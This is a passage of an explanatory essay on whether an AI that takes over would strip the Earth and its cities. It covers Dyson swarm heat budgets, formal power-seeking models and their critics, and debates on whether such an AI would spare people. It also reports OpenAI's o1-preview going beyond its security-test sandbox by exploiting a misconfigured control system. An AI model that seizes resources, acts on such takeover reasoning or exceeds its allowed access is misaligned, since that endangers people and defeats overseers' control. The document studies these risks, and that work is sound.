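Leaving a gap in the swarm would preserve the Earth's sunlight, but the swarm's heat could still make the Earth uninhabitable. Energy used in space ends up as heat, as it does on Earth. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) treats a complete sphere as giving off exactly as much power as its star. A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be at around 630 kelvin (360 °C) and would glow mostly in infrared.

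Without a gap, the Earth would be dark but might not freeze. It would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared. The air would absorb much of that high up, so it is hard to say how warm the ground would be. Plants can't grow on infrared, so people would soon run out of food.

If the collectors left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, the Earth would receive their infrared as well. Doubling the heat it absorbs would warm it by about 48 °C, according to the formula used for waste heat from industry on the ground. The actual warming would be greater because the Earth reflects less infrared than visible light. A note in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that the infrared would cook the Earth unless the agent aimed it carefully.

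An agent could in principle aim the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) suggests that a civilisation could hide from observers around other stars in this way. The agent could also put up a filter that lets visible light through and reflects infrared, as the coatings on energy-saving windows do. If the filter were 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, it would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres across to cover the whole swarm as seen from the Earth. Its area would be about 0.003% of the swarm's.

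Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would not block sunlight from reaching the planet, but they would warm it. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, looked for a solar-panel design that would let life on Earth continue and found that the sphere would have to lie beyond the Earth's orbit. A complete sphere there would still warm the Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. pv magazine reports that a sphere this far out would not endanger life, but Peters writes in a summary of the work that the planet would need a system to control its temperature.

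His compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It covers 22% of the sky around the Sun, turns 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warms the Earth by less than 3 °C. Sparing the Earth this way means losing 78% of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's $170 billion would be about $133 billion. The swarm also needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, roughly six times as much as Mercury contains if its rock resembles the Earth's. The agent would have to get the rest from a planet such as Venus, or from the Earth, which the compromise is meant to spare.

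None of these designs would help if the agent took the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would turn at least half the Sun's mass and energy into computers and other machines, because the Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years. A star with half the Sun's mass gives off about 8% as much light. The Earth would also drift out to about twice its present distance as the Sun's pull weakened, so it would get about 2% of today's sunlight even through a perfect gap.

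### What would happen to the cities

If the agent sent its heat elsewhere and left no gap, the Earth would freeze. The air holds so little heat that inland temperatures could fall by up to 2 °C a day at first, and most land would be below freezing within weeks. The oceans would stay liquid under their ice for much longer.

Buildings would survive the first winters about as well as abandoned houses in Siberia do. Pipes would burst, but brick and concrete can stand for a long time in dry cold. Over thousands of years, however, the surface would get cold enough for the air to freeze. The frozen air would lie about ten metres deep and weigh ten tonnes per square metre, at least fifty times what an ordinary roof can carry. That weight could crush most buildings on Earth even if the agent never touched them.

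Keeping people alive would take much less energy than keeping the Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than a twentieth of a cent. Yudkowsky's article and the book's supplement both use the 800-gigawatt figure to show how little energy people need.

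But 800 gigawatts is only the energy in the food. Crops turn about 1% of the light they receive into something people can eat, and lamps waste perhaps half their electricity. Growing everyone's food indoors would therefore take about 160 terawatts (TW), eight times all the energy people use today. The agent could use less energy by making food chemically or with microbes.

The agent could also light the Earth artificially. Replacing all the sunlight would take about six times as much light as the Earth now receives from the Sun, assuming the swarm turns a third of the light it collects into power and the lamps turn half of that power back into light. This is still about 5,000 times less than a swarm at Mercury's distance would lose through a simple hole. Lighting only the world's cropland, in the colours plants use, would take much less, but the agent would then have to warm the planet with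 some of the swarm's infrared.

| What the agent provides | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion | What happens to cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people, with no losses | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents | Frozen and abandoned |
| Indoor farms and today's energy use | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 24 cents | Frozen outside; usable only if sealed and heated |
| Lamps over all cropland, warmth from the swarm | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | $4 | Dark outside, but perhaps habitable |
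| The Earth's own sunlight, with no other losses | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 | Much as now |
| Artificial light for the whole planet | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | $460 | Much as now |
| A simple hole that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million | Much as now |
| A band that lets light out all year round | 0.7% | $1.3 billion | Much as now |

These figures are rough and cover only energy, not the work of building lamps and farms. The last four options also assume that the agent keeps the swarm's infrared off the Earth. Still, an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do so with energy equivalent to between a few hundredths of a cent and a quarter on Arnault's scale. With that little energy, it would probably move people into shelters and let the cities freeze.

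## A mathematical model of an indifferent agent

An indifferent agent would supposedly take anything that brings it a net gain, however small. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test this claim. They admit that the proofs are not difficult and that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already found the argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because its assumptions are explicit, including a few that people tend to leave unstated when they make the argument in words.

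### How the model works

The model divides the universe into regions, each with a finite number of possible states. A region might be a town, with states such as "standing", "half demolished" and "rubble". At each time step, the agent picks an action for every region, and the action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent can always choose to do nothing.

The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it sends there, so it can't knock down a house without sending an excavator. After each step, it gets back whatever resources its actions produced or left unused. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter. Knowing how to travel through space, for example, can open up regions the agent couldn't reach before.

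The agent's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, is a sum over the regions:

V = V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … + Vₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i when the plan ends, so V depends only on these final states. The agent carries out the plan with the highest V that its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same number to V in every state. For example, a town might add zero whether it is standing or reduced to rubble.

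A *null action* brings in no new resources, so painting a house is a null action but pulling the copper out of its walls is not. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. If it needs no resources to begin with, it is a *free lunch*. The formal definition requires every step to return at least as much as it uses. The paper's own example, solar panels, doesn't meet this requirement, because they take a lot of energy to make and return it only later. The definition fits such projects only if we treat the whole job as one step.

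Suppose the agent has a plan that takes nothing from a town to which it is indifferent, and the town contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves spare. According to Lemma 1, the agent can add the cheap lunch to its plan and get the same utility. This is because the agent gets back everything it used in the town, so it can still do all it had planned elsewhere. The town ends up in a different state, but that doesn't change V.

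So if the original plan was the best available, the plan with the cheap lunch is equally good (Theorem 1). This shows only that the agent might take things from the town. Theorem 2 shows that every optimal plan takes something from the town if the town's resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that isn't quite indifferent to the town. It still takes something if its gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in value it places on the town's best and worst states.

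Theorem 2 shows only that the agent takes something. An agent that draws electricity from a town's power station fits that conclusion, as does one that puts solar panels on the roofs. To conclude that an agent would demolish the houses, we also have to assume that it gets more from them as scrap than from any use that leaves them standing.

### Houses, a mine and a workshop

An example with three regions (a workshop, a mine and houses) shows how much the agent's choices depend on the energy used and returned. The agent values only the machines in its workshop, at one point each, and each takes 20 units of energy to build. It starts with 100 units. Working the mine uses 50 units and returns 250, but the agent can do this only once. Dismantling the houses uses 30 units and returns 70, roughly the same ratio as for the metal in the Michigan house.

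If the agent leaves the houses alone, it ends up with 300 units and builds 15 machines. If it strips them too, it has 340 units and builds 17. Theorem 2 applies, so every optimal plan takes the houses' metal. Contrary to Tipler's argument from plenty, a richer mine wouldn't change this in the model. If the mine returned 2,050 units instead of 250, the agent would still build two more machines by stripping the houses, 107 instead of 105.

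Suppose instead that the workshop has room for only 12 machines. The mine already provides more than enough energy, so the 40 extra units from the houses are useless, and stripping the houses is no better or worse than leaving them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares deliberately don't specify which of several equally good plans the agent chooses, so whether it strips the houses depends on how it breaks ties.

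Finally, suppose the houses are harder to take apart, so that dismantling them uses 90 units and still returns 70. An agent that dismantled them would build 14 machines instead of 15. When dismantling uses more than it returns, leaving things alone does take fewer resources, as the LessWrong reader claimed in 2025.

| Version of the example | Machines if the houses stand | Machines if the agent strips them | Best plan |
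|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling uses 30 units and returns 70 | 15 | 17 | Strip them |
| The same, with room for 12 machines | 12 | 12 | Either |
| Dismantling uses 90 units and returns 70 | 15 | 14 | Leave them |
| Dismantling uses 30 and returns 70, but there is time for only one job | 15 | 7 | Leave them |

In the last row, the agent has one excavator and must choose between the mine and the houses. The agent never faces this choice in the original model, because its plan can be any length and it loses nothing by finishing late. The excavator would finish at the mine and then drive to the houses. The model therefore leaves out the shortage of machine time, which is one of the best reasons for an agent to leave a brick terrace alone.

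*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog post announcing the work, says agents will nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to justify the effort of extracting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that the Earth would fail this test. Their evidence is the energy in sunlight and living things, which is much more relevant to forests than to concrete. The theorems refute the argument from plenty, but whether a particular building is worth the effort still has to be measured.

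The model also understates the danger to the town. In the model, regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so a town that the agent never touches is safe. In reality, the mine's waste heat could make the town unlivable, and a swarm of solar collectors could darken it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that separate regions are unrealistic. Their model covers two of the four ways to lose a building, those in which the agent wants the materials or the site.

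### An agent that cares, but not about what you care about

The paper's example is a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt out. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others.

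Suppose people live in a region to which the agent gives zero weight. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere for the agent to improve, it burns all the bits in the people's region, or all but one. If two were left, it could burn one and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere it values. The example assumes that burning a bit takes no effort, so it doesn't address the argument from effort.

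If the region has some weight, the agent's behaviour depends on what else is available. For example, three regions might each hold one bit: a 1 worth one point, a 0 that would be worth three points if it became a 1, and a 0 that would be worth two. With only the first two bits, the agent burns the 1 to improve the 0, raising its total from one point to three. With all three, it does better to burn the two-point 0, which preserves the 1 and brings the total to four points.

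The people in a region may be no better off if the agent gives their region more weight. Suppose they like the pattern 0101. An agent that gives their region a low weight burns everything and leaves XXXX, while one that gives it a high weight may leave 1111, so they don't get their pattern in either case. Similarly, an AI that valued a city for the number of people it could hold might replace the terraced houses with towers.

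But this result depends on what the agent counts. If it gave points for every unchanged bit, a high enough weight would preserve the pattern exactly. The example shows that valuing a place isn't always enough to protect it, but it doesn't show that an AI would have values that fail to do so.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of the model, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He thinks the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity needs the very strong premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something like power or resources far enough to cause that outcome. He gives five reasons why the theorems don't establish this premise.

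Thorstad uses *premise shifting* to mean proving something other than what the argument needs. He says it is no surprise that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat humans badly, and compares this to how he grinds coffee beans every morning with little thought for their welfare. If the agent does care a little, the theorem is about trade-offs between regions, which are similar to the trade-offs between people, nations and generations that philosophers have long studied. Thorstad says Benson-Tilsen and Soares haven't shown that an AI's trade-offs would go as far as disempowering everyone.

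A defender can reply that some people did deny the unsurprising part. Tipler thought abundance would protect us even from agents with no concern for us. The theorems address the right premise for the narrower question of what an indifferent agent would do to a town.

The *wise fool problem* is that the agent is clever enough to take over the world but has a goal as crude as counting bits. Thorstad thinks a mind that sophisticated should be able to consider reasons against harmful trade-offs, as human philosophers do. The best reply is that Theorem 2 allows the agent's aims for the rest of the universe to be arbitrarily subtle, provided they add up across regions and none of them concerns the town. The agent could also understand a reason against a trade-off without acting on it.

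Thorstad also objects to *designer neutrality*. No designer sets the weights in the bit universe, but real AIs have designers, who could give the human region a high weight. The agent would then move resources towards people instead of away from them. But the pattern 0101 shows why this may not be enough, because the designers would also have to get the agent to value the right thing about the region. Today's developers also don't set weights like these directly. They train a system and then try to find out what goals it has learned.

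Thorstad uses *threat durability* to mean that a danger should count for less if it has an easy fix. One fix he suggests is to multiply the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. In the example with the mine, leaving the houses gives 15 points and stripping them gives 17. The agent would therefore strip them only if that probability were above 88%, and for occupied homes it would be close to zero.

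That fix works well for small gains, such as the gain from any one street. It is less reliable when the stakes are high, because an agent that could make itself a thousand times better off would accept a probability of 1%. Thorstad's alternative, ignoring every act below a fixed probability, doesn't have this weakness. With either fix, the agent has to predict people's judgement honestly and not find a way to make them approve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would agree that fixes are needed, since they recommend research on limited agents and better goals, but they disagree with Thorstad about how hard the fixes are.

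The remaining objection, *amorality*, is that many power-seeking theorems apply only to agents that lack moral understanding or aren't moved by it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks we can't assume that a superintelligence would be like this. He describes asking the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused on moral grounds.

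The chatbot's understanding of the problem is encouraging, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would do. The objection is still fair, because the theorems show what follows if an AI is indifferent, without estimating how likely it is to be indifferent. Someone who expects superintelligences to be decent can therefore accept the proofs.

### Agents with unknown goals

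Other philosophers have asked what to expect from an agent when we know nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines drawing an agent's desires at random. Every complete way the world could turn out gets its own score, and the draw doesn't favour any outcome over another.

In a one-off choice between two acts, such as stripping a town or leaving it, an agent like this is equally likely to prefer either one. With more than two options, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. Gallow measures predictability by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. In one example with three options, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act and a 29% chance of choosing the least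 predictable.

Gallow finds two more tendencies, towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. He also argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, a superintelligence could have a use for the copper in a wall and still not find it worth the time and risk of extracting it.

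The even odds get worse for the town as the agent's options multiply. If it could leave the town alone or remake it in any of 99 ways, all with certain results, there would be only a 1% chance that it would most prefer to leave the town alone. But that figure depends on how we count the options. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), according to which agents tend to avoid being switched off because "off" is one state and "on" leads to many. He imagines replacing "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose to go there.

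Gallow's random agents also differ from indifferent ones. They give a separate score to every possible world, so they almost never regard a standing town and a ruined one as equally good. A more realistic AI might want only to prove theorems or make paperclips. It would be indifferent between vast numbers of worlds, and extra energy would nearly always help it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow says that critics should object to his way of spreading probabilities over desires, and asks what they would use instead. That is a reasonable request, but nobody knows enough about the goals of future AIs to meet it.

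Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

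But many choices can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that likes all but one outcome prefers the first position, where it can be certain of avoiding the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

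Tarsney's results leave some choices unsettled, including whether an agent would demolish a city. Demolition would give the agent energy but remove the option of having that city, while taking control of the city without damaging it would remove no options. His argument therefore gives agents a reason to seize cities, but no general reason to dismantle them.

The defenders' best answer is that losing an option matters only to an agent that might want to use it. An indifferent agent loses nothing it values by destroying the city, so the extra energy is a pure gain in power. The argument then depends on Theorem 2's condition that the energy must be worth the effort.

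Tarsney adds that power should be a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt most agents. This condition fits an AI that is about to take over better than one that already has. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that an AI might want power but not enough to seek human extinction, just as states that seek power don't always try to destroy their competitors.

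### Does the agent always want more?

In the first version of the workshop example, the agent can make another machine with every 20 units of energy, and it values the hundredth machine as much as the first. If it wants only 12 machines, the argument for stripping the houses no longer holds. Much therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would ever have all the resources it wants.

A goal with an upper limit works best when the job can be finished quickly. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or use your atoms for something else, because that would delay the milk.

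The limit is less reliable if the agent can't be sure it has succeeded. The regions model has no uncertainty, but a real agent might suspect that it had miscounted the 12 machines, or that one would break. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom made this point about an AI told to make a million paperclips. If energy from the houses could power one more check, an indifferent agent would have a tiny reason to take them. That reason disappears if taking the houses carries a risk, such as a fire that spreads to the workshop.

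Another proposal, which the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956, is an agent that accepts any plan that passes some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the threshold is 10 machines. Plans that produce 14, 15 and 17 machines all pass, so the rule gives the agent no reason to choose one that spares the houses. It might even dismantle houses when doing so uses more energy than it yields.

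We could also ask the agent to reach its threshold with as little effort as possible, but this would protect people's homes only if something else were easier to take. For 10 machines, the agent would need 200 units of energy, so it would work the mine and leave the houses alone. For seven machines, it would need only 140. The houses would supply the missing 40 units, and dismantling them uses 30 units while opening the mine uses 50, so the agent would strip the houses instead of opening the mine.

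Confining the agent's goal to one place helps even less. In the example, the agent is willing to take the houses apart because it cares about nothing outside its workshop. The designers would have to limit where it gets its resources as well as where it wants results. A deadline helps more, because the excavator may never get to the houses if the agent has to finish by Friday. But a deadline also makes distant asteroids less useful to the agent and nearby materials, which may include a city, more useful.

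#### Why Yudkowsky expects AIs to push hard

Yudkowsky thinks hopes for an easygoing superintelligence are misplaced, partly because companies wouldn't settle for one. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would carry on. Training AIs on harder and harder problems also teaches them to check their work, notice mistakes and try another approach. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but fights for every pawn because that is part of being good at winning.

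This argument strongly supports the claim that companies will build persistent AIs, but it gives less support to the claim that those AIs will want unlimited resources. Companies want an AI that finishes difficult work, and most work has an end. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays to win until checkmate, but it doesn't seek anything outside the game.

Yudkowsky's example from 2024 has the same limitation. In a security test, OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the program failed to start. The model searched the network and found a badly configured control system. It tried briefly to find out why the program had failed, then used the control system to start a new copy with a command that printed the string. This is good evidence that an AI system can go well beyond what its developers intended in order to complete a task,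 but we can't infer from it whether an AI would seek more energy or metal once it had finished.

Yudkowsky also argues that laziness might not last, because a lazy AI could decide that the easiest way to do its work is to build a successor that isn't lazy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same worry about agents that stop at "good enough", since building a powerful helper is a sure way to pass the threshold. This is a real weakness, because the threshold rule doesn't forbid building one. But building a superintelligence takes effort too, and the lazy AI would have to trust its successor not to turn against it. An AI that could make its 10 machines directly would have little reason to take that risk.

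Yudkowsky's best argument concerns AIs with many goals. Training might produce an AI that wants a hundred things. Suppose 99 of them have limits and the AI can satisfy them all with a small part of the Earth's resources. If the last has no limit, the AI can always do slightly better by using more energy, so that goal alone determines how it uses the remaining resources. He thinks one such goal would be enough to make the AI want to enclose the Sun.

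The argument works if none of the other 99 goals gives the AI a reason to leave cities alone. But if training produces such varied and hard-to-control goals, it is difficult to be confident that all of them will be indifferent to people and their homes. One might be a preference for keeping people's homes as they are, and even a weak preference could outweigh the gain from dismantling a house if that gain is tiny.

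## An AI with a small reason to leave people alone

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that even a slight preference for leaving people alone would outweigh anything an AI could gain by killing them. People have disputed this ever since.

### A hundred dollars a year

Christiano guessed that killing humans would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. The world produces about $100 trillion a year, so the same share of humanity's total output would be between $100 and $100,000 a year. He thinks most human societies would pay far more than $100 a year to preserve the environment, help aliens, avoid killing strangers they mostly don't care about, or even respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

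The US government, for example, spends more than $100 million a year on the wild horses and burros on public land. That is about a millionth of world output, which is a thousand times the top of Christiano's range.

In terms of the regions model, Christiano's argument is that an agent that cared slightly about a town would nearly always lose more, by its own values, than it gained by taking from the town. But he allows that the preference could go either way. An AI that slightly preferred the Earth as one giant data centre would tear down the cities even if it had no need for the extra computing. His argument therefore shows that people's fate depends much more on what the AI wants for them than on what it could make out of them, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

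If each year of delay loses one part in 5.5 billion, an AI willing to give up a billionth for people's sake could wait about five and a half years. One willing to give up a trillionth could wait two days. Both would count as caring "a tiny bit", but only the first could wait the month or so that Christiano thinks it would take to keep the Earth livable.

### Peaches and apples

Christiano's comparison assumes that an AI would set aside a small share of its resources for people, as a government does for horses. A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks this is a mistake. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. By the same reasoning, if saving the Earth means losing a galaxy, an AI that slightly likes the Earth would save it only if it valued the Earth more than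 that galaxy, even if it has billions of others.

Another reader described an AI that they thought would spare people. It loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, so it would leave them the Sun. The reader thought it would also slow its expansion for them, but it would wait only about a quarter of an hour, because a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars.

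Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, answers that by slight caring he means that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however many it had. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't do this. But he says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

That seems true of people. The commenters reply that people are bad at feeling the difference between one galaxy and a billion, and that nobody should expect a superintelligence to share this weakness. One of them called the idea "absolutely bonkers". Greenblatt thinks an AI's values could easily not grow in proportion to its resources, and nobody has shown which kind of value training tends to produce.

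### Care for something like people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend. He means care that would survive after the AI became as capable as it could and thought its values over. He refers readers to two older ideas rather than arguing for this in the post. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The *fragility of value* is that a goal can match human values in nearly every respect and still lead to a future that people would find worthless.

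His claim makes sense if the difficulty is in getting the AI to care about the right thing. Making the preference a trillionth as strong wouldn't make that easier, though one might expect it to.

Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved substitute for humans, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone. He suggests that people who preserved nature might likewise change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals.

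Christiano finds this too pessimistic. He argues that when ordinary people try to help a creature and see that it hates the help, they try something else. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people object to being killed. Soares replies that people's wishes are often inconsistent, so an AI could grant them one at a time and produce an outcome people would never have chosen.

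Christiano's argument is stronger on the narrow question of killing, since nearly everyone would object loudly. Soares's worry applies more to houses. Many people would accept a better home if a machine offered one, so a whole street could disappear even though nobody wanted to lose it.

### Forty-one stones

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI wouldn't necessarily preserve humanity just because doing so would take few resources. You could easily keep forty-one stones in your house, they point out, but you almost certainly don't. They add that hardly anyone gives the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it in surplus. An AI would spare the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on only if it valued keeping people alive more than any other use of that power.

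Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with Bernard Arnault's fortune. If Arnault spent $77 each on different things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. A random rich agent is therefore very unlikely to pay for any particular cheap thing.

This refutes the claim that an AI would leave people alone just because doing so would take few resources. It is a much weaker objection to Christiano, who argues that the AI might have a reason to leave them alone. People keep some useless objects, such as letters from a dead grandparent, because of where the objects came from. The stones have no connection with the householder, but humans would have built the AI and trained it largely on their writing. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that connection would matter to the AI.

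Even an AI that prefers to leave people alone might not act on that preference. Redwood Research's Greenblatt grants that people and organisations almost never do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Somebody has to notice the task, plan it and check that it gets done, which can take more effort than the task itself. He thinks it "plausible but unlikely" that an AI would want to keep people alive but never get round to it.

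One commenter argued that an AI is less likely to save the Earth if that takes many steps rather than a single act, because it has to keep choosing to do it. If the job takes 30 steps, and at each step there is a one in ten chance that the AI drops it for something it likes better, it will finish only about 4% of the time. Greenblatt thinks an AI that was already organising a huge industrial expansion might be better than a human organisation at seeing the job through. It could also assign a copy of itself only to look after people, which would remove most of the chances to change its mind.

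### Where a small motive might come from

#### Preferences left by training

Today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and companies reward them for treating people well. Christiano thinks this could leave an AI somewhat willing to let weaker beings have what they want. He points out that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, even though evolution wasn't aimed at making humans kind.

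Humans are only one example, and Yudkowsky thinks their kindness depended on a long list of accidents, such as early humans needing to trade favours and being unable to tell exactly who their relatives were. Christiano replies that if ten separate causes pushed humans towards kindness, other minds probably have some causes too. He takes more seriously the objection that evolution shaped people's feelings while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Training could then wear away kindness wherever it got in the way.

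A reader of Redwood Research's post put the chance that developers would give an AI this motive at about 1%. The reader argued that if developers could make an AI care about people properly, it wouldn't have taken over in the first place, and that if they half succeeded, it would be more likely to fill its computers with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day.

Training could also leave an AI with small preferences that are bad for people or their homes. One commenter listed things an AI might vaguely want to do with the Earth, such as saving the ecosystem, growing the economy or making the place beautiful. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do most of these and still keep everyone alive using few resources. Even if that is right, an AI with a slight preference for forests would have a reason to remove suburbs. When Virginia acquired the land for Shenandoah National Park in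 the 1930s, it moved out several hundred families, and workers tore down many of their houses.

#### Curiosity

An AI might want to study people, for example to learn how intelligent life develops, which might help it predict what aliens are like. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI can probably learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination. If an AI did feel fascination, they expect it to find more interesting uses for the matter people are made of, such as building new kinds of mind.

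An AI could also keep records in place of the originals. If it had a historian's interest in the Michigan house, for example, it could scan the house and then recycle the copper. At one byte per cubic millimetre, the scan would take up roughly a terabyte, which fits on a drive that weighs less than a slice of bread.

Living people are harder than buildings to replace with a record, because a researcher can keep asking them questions. But a simulated person could provide some of the answers, and curiosity would lead the AI to spare living people only if it found their answers more useful than anything else it could do with the resources. Curiosity therefore seems to give people weak protection and buildings almost none.

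#### Payment from elsewhere

The AI might also spare people in order to trade with someone else who wants them alive. Its probes could one day meet aliens who would give something for living humans. Christiano and Greenblatt also take seriously *acausal trade*, which is trade between parties that can never communicate. Each side works out what the other wants and keeps its half of the bargain because it predicts that the other will do the same. The AI's trading partner might be a distant civilisation or, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, humans in another branch of history who kept control of their AI.

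A related idea is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If an agent expects others who think like it to make the same choice, then its choice to help with their goals is evidence that they will help with its own, which gives it some reason to help. Christiano thinks this alone could make an AI care a tiny bit about whatever matters a lot to evolved civilisations. Soares replied under *But why would the AI kill us?* that the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

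Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He and Yudkowsky call this their most plausible story in which humanity lives on after an AI takes over, but they don't consider it a happy one, because the aliens might run the copies for their own purposes.

The buyer would have to want humans in particular, more than anything else on offer. A commenter defending Soares quoted the question of why anyone would pay for humans rather than giant gold obelisks. One reader of Greenblatt's post gave trade with aliens a 5 to 10% chance of protecting people, because the aliens would have to see humanity's absence as a loss that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The same reader gave trade with humans in other branches a 1% chance.

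Buyers might also want different things. Another commenter pointed out that some might prefer a perfect frozen copy of humanity to a living population that had changed over millions of years. An AI that didn't know which buyers existed would do best to keep whatever it could sell to the most of them, which is probably a record. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death. But he isn't talking about houses, which an AI could rebuild from a record if a buyer asked for them.

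#### Doubt about whether its victory is real

An AI that had just taken over the world might wonder if it was in a simulation. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that had kept control of its AIs could run simulated AIs, let them believe they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that really had won couldn't tell whether it was one of these simulations, so it would have some reason to be kind too.

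Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability p that it is in such a test. If it spares people, it gains a share R of its potential resources when the test is real and loses a share c when there isn't one. For a small p, sparing people pays if

p × R > c

A month's delay makes c about one part in 66 billion. If the reward were a thousandth of what the AI could have had by winning, it would have reason to leave people alone only when it thought the chance of a test was more than about one in 66 million. Few people could honestly put the chance of anything so strange lower than that.

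The same formula works for any invented test. Somebody might be running simulations to reward AIs that build obelisks, or AIs that waste no time on their makers. The result depends on how much more likely, or more generous, kind testers are than all the others, and nobody knows how to estimate that. Redwood Research's Greenblatt also finds it unclear how this would work out. One point in favor of kind testers is that anyone who had nearly lost control of an AI would have an obvious motive to run the test.

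#### Trade with people

People might hope a superintelligence would spare them in exchange for their work. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this with an example about hot dogs and buns.

In his example, Freedonia needs six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

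| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 18 for hot dogs + 8 for buns = 26 | 9 for 15 hot dogs + 16 for 60 buns = 25 |
| Sylvania | 30 for hot dogs + 20 for buns = 50 | 45 for 45 hot dogs = 45 |

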